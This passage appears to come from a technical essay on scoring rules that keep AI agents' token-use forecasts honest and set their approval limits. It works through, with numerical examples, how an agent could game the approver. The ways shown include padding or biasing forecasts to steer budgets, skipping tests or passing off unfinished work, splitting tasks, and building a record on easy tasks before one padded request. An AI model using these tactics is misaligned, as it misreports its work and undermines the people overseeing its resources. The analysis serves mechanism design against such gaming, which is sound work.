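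Weitzman also says the three numbers should reflect the value of a unit promised in advance, a unit that turns up unexpectedly, and a unit that goes missing. For tokens, β would be the price of capacity reserved ahead of time, α what the approver can recover from capacity returned unused, and γ the cost of finding more at short notice. If only the forecast matters, the numbers need only be in the right proportion. If the agent can also affect how much it uses through effort, they should equal the real values.

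### Predictable methods that cost more

Besides idle rereading, an agent can waste tokens by choosing a method that uses more of them on average but is easier to forecast. The theorem of Bacon and colleagues doesn't cover this choice in general, because it compares doing a task with doing the same task more slowly.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same poor outcome. Under a version of Brier's score, an honest prediction scores 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a score which always rewards recommending the best action can't also strictly reward the expert for predicting anything beyond that action's expected value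 to the decision maker.

Suppose our agent can use its usual method, which needs 2 or 6 units, or a rigid one that always needs 5. Under the pinball loss at 80% with the minimum use charge of 0.2, the usual method has an expected penalty of 1.2 points and the rigid one 1.0. The agent therefore picks the rigid method and uses one more unit on average. At the minimum charge, the total expected penalty is proportional to average use in the 20% of runs that use the most, so the agent tries to reduce use in those runs. The approver would have to raise the charge above 0.4, twice the minimum, before the agent would prefer its usual method.

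The simulation score of Bacon and colleagues leads the agent to the right choice. An honest agent's expected score is C − 2Mμ + μ², which depends only on the mean μ, so the agent prefers the usual method at C − 64 to the rigid one at C − 75. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe all scores with this property as ways of giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. Here an agent that forecasts r in effect holds 2(M − r) shares, each of which loses a point for every unit of tokens used. A low forecast gives the agent more shares, which raises its expected score only if it expects low use.

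An approver who wants quantiles therefore has to accept some preference for predictable methods. This may be reasonable, since a method that always uses 5 units needs a smaller reserve than one that sometimes uses 6. Boeken and colleagues suggest a way to limit the effect. If the approver knows that any two actions differ in expected value by at least Δ, it can score the agent on the value achieved and add a forecast score too small to outweigh Δ. If the agent loses 1 point per unit used, the two methods differ by 1 point. The pinball loss at 80% can't exceed 8 points on tasks of up to 10 units, so any weight λ below one eighth keeps the forecast score from outweighing that difference. Even if the approver doesn't know the gap between methods, such a weight prevents the agent from adding more than 1 unit of expected use to improve its forecast score.

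### Splitting a task and revising the forecast

On a long job, an agent might forecast each stage separately. This can help the approver because early stages often reveal how hard the later ones will be. But it also lets the agent choose how often it is scored.

If scores are negative, an agent with a long queue of tasks can improve its total by working slowly, because it then reaches fewer of them. Bacon and colleagues therefore consider scores that can never be negative, which requires the constant C to be 200 when M = 10. They prove that a worker then always gains by splitting a task into independent subtasks, because it collects C more often, even though separate forecasts of the subtasks are no more informative.

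Suppose the task that needs 2 or 6 units has two halves, which need 1 unit each if the task is easy and 3 each if it is hard. After the first half, the agent knows what the second will need. Forecasting the halves separately lowers the average squared error from 4 to 1, but it raises the use charge by 10 points, because the charge of 20y − y² is higher per unit for small pieces of work. The agent therefore splits the task only if C is at least 7. If the halves were independent, splitting wouldn't reduce the squared error, and the agent would split only if C were at least 8. With C between 7 and 8, the agent splits the task only when the first half is informative enough, but with C = 200 it splits every time.

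Bacon and colleagues fix this by allowing negative scores on the pieces and paying a separate bonus, large enough to offset them, when the whole task is complete. The company must then be able to tell a finished task from a finished subtask. They simulated a task with three subtasks and six ways of grouping them, with at least 10,000 trials for each. When the subtasks were more strongly correlated, the best strategy moved from two forecasts to an average of 2.5. Raising C moved it from one forecast to three and raised the average score the company had to pay.

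The pinball loss with a constant charge per token works better in this example because the agent gains from splitting only when the first half tells it something about the second, provided that the approver doesn't also award a fixed number of points per forecast. Splitting doesn't change the total use charge. For the 80% quantile, it cuts the expected forecast penalty from 0.4 to 0.2 points when the first half predicts the second, and leaves it at 0.4 when the halves are independent.

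Letting the agent revise its forecast during the job is harder. Bacon and colleagues consider three ways to score the revisions and find a problem with each:

- If the score is the average over all forecasts, the agent can submit many of them just before it finishes. In the 2-or-6 example, nine perfect forecasts at the end would cut an average loss of 4 points to 0.4.
- If forecasts are due at fixed intervals, the agent may slow down to reach another one.
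- If the score is an average over time, the agent may linger on the parts of the job that it can predict best.

They leave the problem unsolved. The approver can avoid it by scoring only the forecast made before work begins, but the score then gives the agent no incentive to make later forecasts accurate.

### Several agents working toward one outcome

Large jobs may involve a team of agents, each able to affect the total cost. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies groups of forecasters who can influence the event they are forecasting, with a focus on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For example, a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully could give an employee a reason to sabotage the launch. Shi and colleagues identify all the proper scoring rules that never reward an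 action that harms the principal. Bacon and colleagues note that their own theorem follows from this result once that result is extended to forecasts of a mean.

Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, the principal must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much with this protection as without it. If ten agents share a coding job and each forecasts the total token use, any one of them could waste tokens to make its forecast come true, so each needs a use charge on the total. If the work divides cleanly, metering each part separately and scoring each agent only on its own part would avoid this multiplication.

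Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, found that an outside incentive can also keep forecasts honest. In their model, two employees take turns choosing how hard to work on a project and trading on its chance of success. If high and low effort cost them the same, the market may lead them to slack off and misreport. If the costs differ by a suitable amount, they report truthfully and work exactly as they would have without the market. But if high effort costs more, they choose low effort and honestly forecast its results. For AI agents, an existing penalty on tokens could serve as the use charge, but honest forecasts alone would not show that the agents were working efficiently.

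### Risk, the maximum and unfinished work

Bacon and colleagues assume that the worker is risk-neutral, caring only about the expected score. In the table for M = 10, an agent that cared only about its worst result would forecast 6 instead of 4, because that raises its worst score from C − 88 to C − 84. It still wouldn't gain by wasting tokens, since extra use lowers the score on both easy and hard tasks. Weitzman likewise finds that risk-averse factories choose easier targets.

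Their simulation score also depends on a known maximum, M. If M is 10 and the agent forecasts 12, each extra unit it spends raises its score by 4 points, so it again has an incentive to waste resources. The approver therefore has to reject forecasts above M. Setting M very high avoids the problem but makes the use charge even larger relative to the forecast score. The pinball loss with its constant charge does not need a known maximum.

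The assumption most likely to fail for AI agents is that they can't pass off unfinished work as complete. If an agent can stop after 2 units and have the result accepted, it can forecast 2 every time and score C − 36, far better than the honest score of C − 64. The use charge strengthens this incentive because it rewards the agent for every unit of work it skips.

Weitzman considers a factory that can make up a shortfall with extra effort and finds that it sets a more ambitious target and always meets it. Planners benefit because they can rely on the target. The agent's equivalent is a partial shortcut, saving tokens whenever it is about to exceed its forecast. Suppose saving a token this way is as bad for the agent as losing 1.2 points, which is less than the overrun penalty of 1.8 in the example above. The agent then forecasts its median instead of its 80% quantile and never goes over.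 On the refactoring job, it would forecast 1 million tokens and hold the half of its runs that would have gone over to exactly that figure. The approver would benefit if the agent saved tokens by finding a more efficient fix, but the forecasts would look just as good if it skipped tests.

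## When approval depends on the forecast

An agent's forecast can change its resource use even if the agent never wastes tokens to match it, because the approver acts on the forecast. A higher forecast may bring a larger budget, and the agent may find uses for the extra resources. The approver may instead refuse the task, and then nobody learns how much it would have used. If the approver sets a hard cap, the run may stop early, and the recorded use will then be less than the task needed.

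### Budgets that raise spending

Suppose the approver grants whatever the agent forecasts, and the agent does more when it has more room. It might try a second fix, or run all the tests instead of some of them. If a forecast of r tokens leads to a mean use of a + b·r, the forecast is right on average when r = a + b·r, which gives

r = a/(1 − b).

With a = 600,000 and b = 0.4, a forecast of 1 million tokens is self-confirming. If b were 0.8, the self-confirming forecast would be 3 million. If b is 1 or more, no forecast is self-confirming, because average use always exceeds the forecast. Forecasts of 1 million and 3 million would look equally accurate on the agent's record, so accuracy doesn't show whether the budgets were sensible.

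Whether the agent reports the self-confirming number depends on how the budget affects the spread of costs. Under the quadratic score, its expected penalty is

Var(Y) + (r − a − b·r)².

If the variance is the same at every budget, the best forecast is a/(1 − b). But a larger budget probably makes use more variable too. Suppose the standard deviation is always half the mean:

| Forecast (tokens) | Mean use (tokens) | Variance (billions) | Squared bias (billions) | Expected penalty (billions) |
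|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 840,000 | 176.4 | 57.6 | 234.0 |
| 750,000 | 900,000 | 202.5 | 22.5 | 225.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 250.0 | 0 | 250.0 |

The agent does best by forecasting 750,000 tokens while expecting to use 900,000. It accepts some bias in its forecast because the smaller budget makes its token use easier to predict.

### Why the best forecast is rarely honest

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal case. In their model, a forecaster reports probabilities p for a finite list of outcomes, and f(p) is what it believes after making that report. An honest report is a fixed point, where p = f(p). At least one exists if f is continuous, and exactly one exists if f always shrinks the differences between reports. Yet they show that for every strictly proper score, there is a case where f has only one fixed point and another report scores better. They also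 show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability.

This is because, near a fixed point, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, so a small misreport incurs almost no penalty, but the gain from making the outcome slightly more predictable grows in direct proportion to the change. Honesty is optimal only if a small change in the report does not affect predictability, as in the constant-variance case.

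Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how dishonest the best report can be. The distance between p and f(p) is at most

L_f·L_G/γ.

Here L_f is the most that beliefs can move per unit of change in the report. G is the expected score of an honest forecaster, as a function of its belief. L_G is the steepest slope of G and measures the gain from shifting the outcome. γ is the smallest curvature of G and measures the score lost by misreporting.

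For example, an approver might ask only for the chance that a task stays under 1 million tokens. A more confident answer brings a tighter budget, which makes the agent work more frugally, so a report of p makes the true chance 0.64 + 0.2p. The honest report is 80%, because it makes the true chance 80% too. But the agent gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 90%, which makes the true chance 82%. With this score and two outcomes, the gap between the report and the true chance can't exceed L_f times the report's distance from 50%. Here L_f is 0.2 and the distance is 40 percentage points, so the limit is 8 points, which equals the agent's error.

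With only two outcomes, the approver can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a score whose G grows exponentially, so that G's curvature is large relative to its slope everywhere. But this makes the stakes very uneven. To keep the error in this example under one percentage point, such a score would have to penalize a small misreport about 3,000 times as heavily at a belief of 90% as at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, and they warn that a model trained on one might predict poorly where the stakes are low.

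With three or more outcomes the repair fails, and the smallest error any score can guarantee is roughly proportional to L_f when L_f is small. With three outcomes, beliefs fill a triangle, and G can be pictured as a height above each point. For curvature to be large relative to slope in every direction, the contour lines of G would have to bend sharply everywhere. But such lines close into tiny loops, which can't cover the whole triangle. A token count has more than three possible values, so no score can guarantee nearly honest forecasts of its full distribution.

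In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear effects, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 under the quadratic score. These simulations are toy models, and nobody seems to have measured L_f for an AI agent's resource requests.

### Audits, rival forecasters and repeated runs

One response is to audit forecasts and penalize misreporting directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies yes-or-no forecasts that pull the true probability toward themselves, as in the example above. If p is the honest report, α the strength of the pull and k the weight of the audit penalty, the best report under the quadratic score is

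p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1 and the denominator is positive. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the agent reports 90% without audits, 85% at k = 1.2 and 81% at k = 10.8. It never quite reaches 80%. Chan therefore proposes dropping the forecast score and giving the forecaster constant pay, so that only the audit matters. This works if larger misreports are more likely to fail the audit, which requires the auditor to know something about the true probability. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. A developer could deduct points during training, so the harder part is probably the audit itself.

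Another approach uses competition. In Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, each forecaster's score is its own proper score minus the average score of its rivals. A more predictable outcome helps everyone equally, so nobody gains by bringing it about. Suppose two forecasters predict the 600,000-token job, the approver grants the average of their forecasts, and each one's penalty is its own squared error minus the other's. The variance cancels, and the first forecaster's expected penalty is

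0.6 × [(r₁ − 1 million)² − (r₂ − 1 million)²].

It does best by forecasting 1 million, whatever its rival says.

Hudson's theorem covers a decision maker who asks at least two forecasters what would follow from each action. With a suitable rule for combining their answers, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information.

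Hudson also trained small models in a toy environment with eight actions. Under an ordinary score, the models became more accurate about the actions chosen but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving, even when the two competing models were slightly different versions of the same model.

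For resource requests, the forecasters would have to be separate from the agent that does the work. If one forecaster controlled how many tokens were used and had predicted a higher number than its rival, every extra token would improve its score relative to the rival's.

The approver can also ask the agent to forecast how many tokens it would use at each possible budget, such as 500,000 or 2 million tokens. Boeken and colleagues show that these conditional forecasts always have a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the budget. An agent that spends up to its own forecast breaks this condition. Even when the condition holds, ordinary proper scores can fail, because the agent can misreport its use at one budget to steer the approver toward another at which its use is easier to predict.

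Boeken and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and take that out of the penalty. For a forecast of the mean, two independent runs at the same budget are enough. If they use y₁ and y₂ tokens, the approver makes the penalty

(r − y₁)(r − y₂).

The score's expected value is the squared gap between the forecast r and the true mean, with no variance term, so a more predictable budget no longer improves the score. It requires a second run, which isn't possible for an election or an epidemic, but an approver can restart a coding agent from the same files.

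A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing a suitable training method. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a two-step cycle in which a developer fits a model to data and deploying the model then changes the data. If the developer keeps refitting the forecaster to the latest records, treating them as fixed each time, the forecaster can settle at an honest fixed point. In the 600,000-token job, a forecaster that starts at zero would move to 600,000, then 840,000, then 936,000, and on toward 1 million. Reinforcement learning on live requests would lack this property because it would reinforce any forecast that scored well, including one that scored well by changing the budget.

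### Forecasts that nobody can check

If the approver refuses a request, there is no actual token use to score the forecast against. On the refactoring job, the honest 80% quantile forecast of 1.80 million tokens has an expected pinball loss of 311,000. If the approver refuses everything above 3 million, an agent that maximizes only its score can forecast 3.1 million, be refused, and incur no loss. Awarding points for every scored forecast would lead the agent to seek approval, but only for tasks whose token use it can easily predict.

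When the approver chooses between options, the agent can also use an unchecked forecast to promote the option it prefers. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert, who earns money only by improving these forecasts, agrees with the figure for B but believes A's should be 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and pays the expert for the better forecast about A. Nobody tests the lie about B because B is not hired, which is why *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such manipulation as costless.

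Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no score can make an expert fully honest about every option if the decision maker always takes the one that looks best. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show what does work. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, and divides the score by that chance. If the approver grants a request with probability d and the ordinary score would be S, the agent expects

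d × S/d + (1 − d) × 0 = S,

so its influence on d no longer matters. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be graded and the less likely ones count for proportionally more.

Now suppose the approver's limit is 1.5 million tokens. It approves every request up to that limit and a random 5% of those above it, whose scores it multiplies by 20. The honest forecast for the refactoring job is above the limit:

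| | Always approved | Approved 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the score | 1 | 20 |
| Expected penalty | 311,000 | 311,000 |
| Standard deviation of the penalty | 507,000 | 2.64 million |
| Requests needed for equal precision | 1 | 27 |

The agent still has a reason to be honest, but its record becomes much noisier. The penalty is zero in 95% of cases, but if the approver grants the request and the job uses 5 million tokens, it is 51 million points. With a 1% chance of approval, the standard deviation would be 5.94 million. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of any market with these incentives grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

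The approver must also run some requests it would rather refuse, and the agent has to believe the approver will do so. That seems acceptable when the only objection is the token bill, but not when the task itself might do harm. The approver doesn't have to fix its approval probabilities in advance, but it has to know which ones it used.

The theorem also assumes that the expert doesn't care which option wins, but an agent that wants the budget does. Boutilier deducts what the decision is worth to the expert, but assumes that the decision doesn't change the quantity being forecast. Neither result covers an agent that wants a larger budget and would also use more tokens if it got one.

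In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid random choices by scoring forecasts against a signal that the decision maker receives whatever it decides. For a token request, the signal might be an estimate of token use from a second agent that inspected the same code. The first agent would forecast that estimate, and the approver could score the forecast even after refusing the request. This works only if the estimate is informative about actual token use and the first agent can't influence the estimate. The approver also has to learn how to turn forecasts of the estimate into forecasts of token use.

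### When a cap hides the full cost

Even if the approver grants the request, it may stop the run at a fixed cap. The meter then shows that the task needed more than the cap, but not how much more. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before some patients have fallen ill. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, solve it by applying the cap to both the forecast and the outcome before scoring the forecast.

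The bug fix from the first section usually takes at most 400,000 tokens but has a 10% chance of using 2 million. Suppose the approver stops every run at 500,000, and compare this task with one whose worst case is 10 million:

| | Worst case 2 million | Worst case 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of full cost | 370,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Mean of capped use | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| 80% quantile of full cost | 400,000 | 400,000 |
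| 80% quantile of capped use | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 95% quantile of full cost | 2 million | 10 million |
| 95% quantile of capped use | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The cap doesn't affect the 80% quantile, because it changes only use above 500,000. The pinball loss on capped use therefore still rewards an honest answer of 400,000. The agent can show only that its 95% quantile is at or above the cap.

The quadratic score on capped use rewards a forecast of 220,000 for both tasks. That forecast is right if the approver wants to know how much each task will use under the cap, but not if it wants to know how much finishing the task would require. No other score can recover the mean uncapped use from these records, because the records are identical for the two tasks.

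If a score fills in the missing costs from the agent's own forecast, the agent could exploit it. Jonkers and colleagues tested five scores that do this. In a simulation designed to expose the weakness, four of them ranked the true forecast below one that put nearly all its probability on the highest costs. The scores the researchers propose, which keep the correction independent of the forecast, ranked the true forecast first in all four of their simulations.

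If the approver needs the full mean, it can lift the cap on a random 5% of runs and score the mean forecast only on those, weighting each score by 20. For the bug fix, it would see the 2-million-token case about once in 200 runs. The choice of runs has to be independent of how many tokens they need, given what the approver knew when it received the forecast. Extending the budget only for runs that look nearly finished breaks this condition, because those runs probably need fewer tokens than the ones the approver stops.

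## Track records that set later approval limits

The agent has an incentive to score well because its scores affect its approval limit. The rule that turns scores into a limit is therefore part of that incentive, and some natural rules reward dishonest forecasts.

### From scores to a record

The simplest record is the average penalty over all past tasks, but it gives a task from last year the same weight as yesterday's. To discount old results, the approver can update the record after each task:

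new record = (1 − η) × old record + η × latest penalty.

With η = 0.05, a result loses half its weight after about 14 tasks, and the record is about as noisy as a plain average of 39 tasks. With η = 0.2, the record responds faster but is as noisy as a plain average of nine tasks.

Discounting older scores also affects how hard the agent tries, since a careful forecast takes work, such as inspecting the code first. Lagziel and Lehrer (2023), in *Performance Cycles*, model a worker whose pay depends on past and current output. If only the last two periods count, the worker does best by alternating between more and less effort, with the swings shrinking over time. If the whole history counts, a highly rated worker can put in less effort. Incentives are strongest when past results have no weight, but an approver can't ignore them entirely, because a limit based on the latest score alone would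 mostly reflect luck.

The record also has to allow for task difficulty. An honest 80% quantile forecast has an expected pinball loss of 311,000 on the refactoring job, but only about 4,900 on a typo fix with a median of 50,000 tokens and a log standard deviation of 0.3. Much of this gap comes from scale, and the approver can remove that part by computing the loss on the logarithm of token use. The honest answer is still the 80% quantile, and the expected losses become 0.196 for the refactoring job and 0.084 for the typo fix.

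The rest of the gap exists because typo fixes are easier to predict. To correct for this, the approver can subtract the penalty that a reference forecast, perhaps from a statistical model, would have received on the same task. Hudson uses the same subtraction between rival forecasters. It keeps the score proper as long as the agent can't influence the reference, and it removes some of the effect of luck, since an unusual run raises both penalties. Dividing instead of subtracting is riskier. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out that dividing each forecaster's score by the total of all scores gives forecasters a reason to misreport.

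### What a cut-off does to honest forecasts

An approver might raise an agent's limit once its track record meets a set standard. Suppose each task needs 2 units with probability 75% and 6 units with probability 25%, where a unit is 100,000 tokens, and the agent can't change what it uses. Under the quadratic score, the honest forecast is the mean, 3 units. The approver doubles an agent's limit if its penalties on ten tasks total 30 points or less. After nine tasks, agent A has 29.5 points and agent B has 25.

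| Forecast for the tenth task | Penalty if easy | Penalty if hard | Expected penalty | A's chance of a higher limit | B's chance of a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 (honest) | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 100% |

Agent A's average score is slightly worse than the required 3 points per task, so it gambles on the task being easy. Agent B's average is slightly better, so it chooses the forecast that can't go badly wrong. Both accept a lower expected score to improve their chance of a higher limit.

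Competition for one prize has a similar effect. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which three forecasters all know that an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. If all three report the mean, each wins one time in three. If one instead reports slightly less, it wins almost half the time, because it is closest to nearly every outcome below the mean. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, run by the data science company Kaggle, also played strategically, modeling the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games and then searching for the entry most likely to win a prize. For yes-or-no events, Witkowski and colleagues prove that any rule that always makes honesty strictly best must pick the winner partly by chance.

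### Limits and lotteries that are linear in the score

The distortion disappears if the limit is a linear function of the score, for example if each extra point of average penalty lowers the limit by 500,000 tokens. The agent then maximizes its expected limit by minimizing its expected penalty, whatever its record so far. But this works only if the agent values every token of the limit equally. If its largest job needs 3 million tokens, it gains nothing from a higher limit, so 3 million acts as a hidden cut-off. Any minimum or maximum the approver sets on the limit has the same effect.

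A lottery avoids this problem by making the chance of a higher limit linear in the score. In the example, no forecast between 2 and 6 can lose more than 16 points, so the approver could set the chance of doubling the limit at 1 minus the total penalty divided by 160. Agent A then has a 79.7% chance if it forecasts honestly and a 79.1% chance with either alternative. Agent B's chances are 82.5% and 81.9%. Honesty is best for both, whatever their attitude to risk, as long as they prefer the higher limit. But the incentive is weak, because honesty raises each agent's chance by only 0.6 percentage points, whereas misreporting under the cut-off raised A's chance by 75 percentage points and B's by 25.

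When several agents compete for one large allocation, the approver can use the lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed. With n agents and scores between 0 and 1, higher being better, each agent wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

Honest forecasting is always an agent's best strategy, and the most accurate agent has the best chance of winning. With n agents, that chance can't exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among ten agents wins at most one time in five. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other rule that makes honesty the best strategy reliably does better.

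With many tasks, the approver can hold a separate lottery for each and give the allocation to the agent that wins most often. The most accurate agent's chance of getting the allocation approaches certainty as the number of independent tasks grows. Agents still do best by forecasting honestly if they learn nothing about one task from the others.

The same idea works for a single agent. The approver could randomly draw a pass or a fail for each task, with the chance of a pass linear in the score, and raise the limit after eight passes in ten. This cut-off gives the agent no reason to misreport, because the agent can do no better on any task than to maximize its chance of a pass. If the raise depends on the tenth task, an honest forecast in the example has an 81% chance of passing and the alternatives have 75%, so the incentive to be honest is also stronger when the task affects the outcome.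 The approver should make the draws only after all ten forecasts are in, since an agent that already had eight passes would have no reason to forecast the remaining tasks honestly.

An approver may instead divide a fixed budget among several agents, cut an agent's share after a bad forecast, and rescale the shares so that they add up to one. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that this rescaling gives forecasters a reason to misreport even under a proper score. In the paper's example, one forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and all the others say 0%. If the event happens, the others' shares are cut, so a good score earns the first forecaster a larger share than it would if the event didn't happen. With three forecasters and a penalty that can cut a share by up to half, the first forecaster's best report is about 53%.

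Their solution is to multiply each share by

1 − η × (own penalty − average penalty, weighted by share).

The shares then add up to one without rescaling, and each is linear in the agent's own penalty. On data from a forecasting contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, the method did almost as well as a standard one that doesn't ensure honesty. The proof assumes that experts care only about their share in the next round. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a result that experts who care about all later rounds have little to gain from lying under a standard method. Over T rounds, the misreports worth making shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

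### Why calibration is a weak test

If an approver skips the scores and only checks that token use stays within the agent's 80% quantile four times in five, an agent that knows nothing about its tasks can pass. It can forecast the maximum, say 10 million tokens, on four tasks out of five and zero on the fifth. Its coverage would be exactly 80%, but on refactoring jobs its average pinball loss would be 1.6 million, about five times that of an honest, informed agent.

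A stricter test would catch this trick. The agent states the chance that each task will stay under 1 million tokens, and the approver checks that about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance do so, and likewise for every other stated chance. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can also pass this test, on any sequence of outcomes, if it picks its forecasts partly at random. Without randomness, an adversary could make it fail by pushing a task over the limit whenever the forecaster rated it more likely than not to stay under, and keeping it under otherwise.

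Other tests have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, call a test manipulable if an ignorant expert can be nearly sure of passing it, whatever happens. They review results showing that a test is manipulable if it uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way and rarely rejects an expert who knows the true probabilities. Shmaya proved a very general version of this result. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a nonmanipulable test, but it requires the expert to provide a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. An agent's token forecasts aren't such a theory.

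An agent that does know its tasks can exploit a calibration test in another way. Suppose half of its tasks have a 90% chance of staying under 1 million tokens and half have a 50% chance, and the approver waives review when the stated chance is at least 70%. An honest agent avoids review on half of its tasks. An agent that says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and avoids review on all of them. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that in the long run an informed expert can pass a calibration test only by reporting its true forecasts or merging them into vaguer ones with the same average. If the penalty for failing is high enough, the expert does best by passing the test with whichever merger benefits it most.

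The Brier score would penalize the pooling. Its expected value is 0.17 for the honest agent and 0.21 for the one that always says 70%, and lower is better. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) explain the difference by splitting the score into calibration and refinement. Calibration measures how far each stated probability is from the observed frequency, and refinement measures how much outcomes vary among tasks that received the same forecast. Pooling leaves the calibration part at zero but increases the refinement part. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the whole score.

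They also show that poor calibration is easy to repair. The approver can replace each forecast with the observed frequency on earlier tasks with the same forecast, which in the long run improves the score by the full calibration part. This can't repair poor refinement, because the agent's forecasts never separated the easy tasks from the hard ones.

### Good records on easy tasks

A proper score doesn't stop an agent from choosing which tasks it gets scored on. Forty typo fixes use about 2.1 million tokens in total. If they earn the agent an approval limit of 5 million tokens, it can make one padded request for more than twice what it used on all forty fixes.

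The damage to the agent's record would be small. If it forecasts 5 million tokens for the refactoring job, its expected penalty is 761,000, 450,000 more than for an honest forecast. With η = 0.05, this raises its average penalty by 22,500, and half of that increase is gone 14 tasks later. The damage matters even less to an agent that expects a developer to replace it soon.

Subtracting a reference forecast's penalty only partly helps, because an agent that picks its own tasks can look for ones where the reference is poor. It is safer for the approver to assign the scored tasks. The approver can also tie the limit to the size of the tasks in the record, for instance by capping it at twice the largest job the agent has forecast well. Or the approver can give large tasks more weight. That weight should depend on the reference forecast, not the agent's, because otherwise the agent could reduce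 the weight of a risky task by forecasting low.

### The ratchet effect

A track record usually includes how much the agent used as well as how well it forecast. If the approver sets budgets from past use, an agent that finishes a job with few resources gets a smaller budget next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) describe it in central planning, where firms held back output to avoid tougher targets. They expect some form of it in any long relationship in which one side has hidden information.

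Basing budgets on past runs removes the agent's reason to pad its forecasts, but it gives the agent a reason to waste tokens. Suppose each budget is a discounted average of past use, with weight η = 0.05 on the latest run. One extra token spent now raises the next budget by 0.05 tokens, the one after that by 0.0475, and so on, for a total of one token. If a token of budget is worth 0.1 points to the agent, and it values each later task 5% less than the one before, the extra token earns it about 0.05 points. To offset this gain under a pinball loss at 80% with weight 1, the charge on token use has to rise from 0.2 to 0.25 points per token, or to 0.3 if the agent values later tasks as much as the current one.

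*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) models a firm whose cost depends on its natural efficiency and its effort. A regulator sees only the cost and uses it to write the next contract. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first contract can lead every type of firm to reveal its efficiency, because a firm that poses as slightly less efficient loses almost nothing now and gains a real advantage later, when the regulator demands less of it.

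If the regulator can commit to ignoring what it learns, its best plan is to offer the same contract twice, and the ratchet effect disappears. Laffont and Tirole doubt that regulators can usually make this commitment, since one administration can't bind the next. An approver could write the rule into software, but a later approver could rewrite it. An approver could also base each agent's budget on other agents' runs, so that an agent's spending doesn't affect its own budget. This would not work well for copies that a developer trains together, because they would all gain if they all learned to overspend.

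The evidence from people is mixed. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory, but these nearly disappeared when firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance, but that people who had performed well saw their next targets as easier to meet. The researchers therefore rejected the ratchet hypothesis. Raising standards after good results need not penalize those results if the ability to meet the standards rises faster.

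### How many tasks a record needs

Suppose the approver asks for the 80% quantile and wants to catch an agent that reports its 95% quantile instead. An honest agent should exceed its forecast on 20% of tasks and the padding agent on only 5%. If the approver accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest agent and wants a 90% chance of catching the other, the usual approximation for independent tasks gives

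n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 1.282 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.15]² ≈ 39.

The exact test needs 44 tasks because overruns come in whole numbers. The approver flags an agent that overruns on four or fewer of them, whereas an honest agent would average about nine overruns.

Smaller amounts of padding take much longer to detect, especially from the average penalty. For refactoring jobs, the same approximation gives:

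| Quantile reported | Excess over honest forecast | Tasks needed, counting overruns | Tasks needed, using average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 39 | 94 |
| 90% | 36% | 110 | 1,300 |
| 85% | 15% | 500 | 42,000 |

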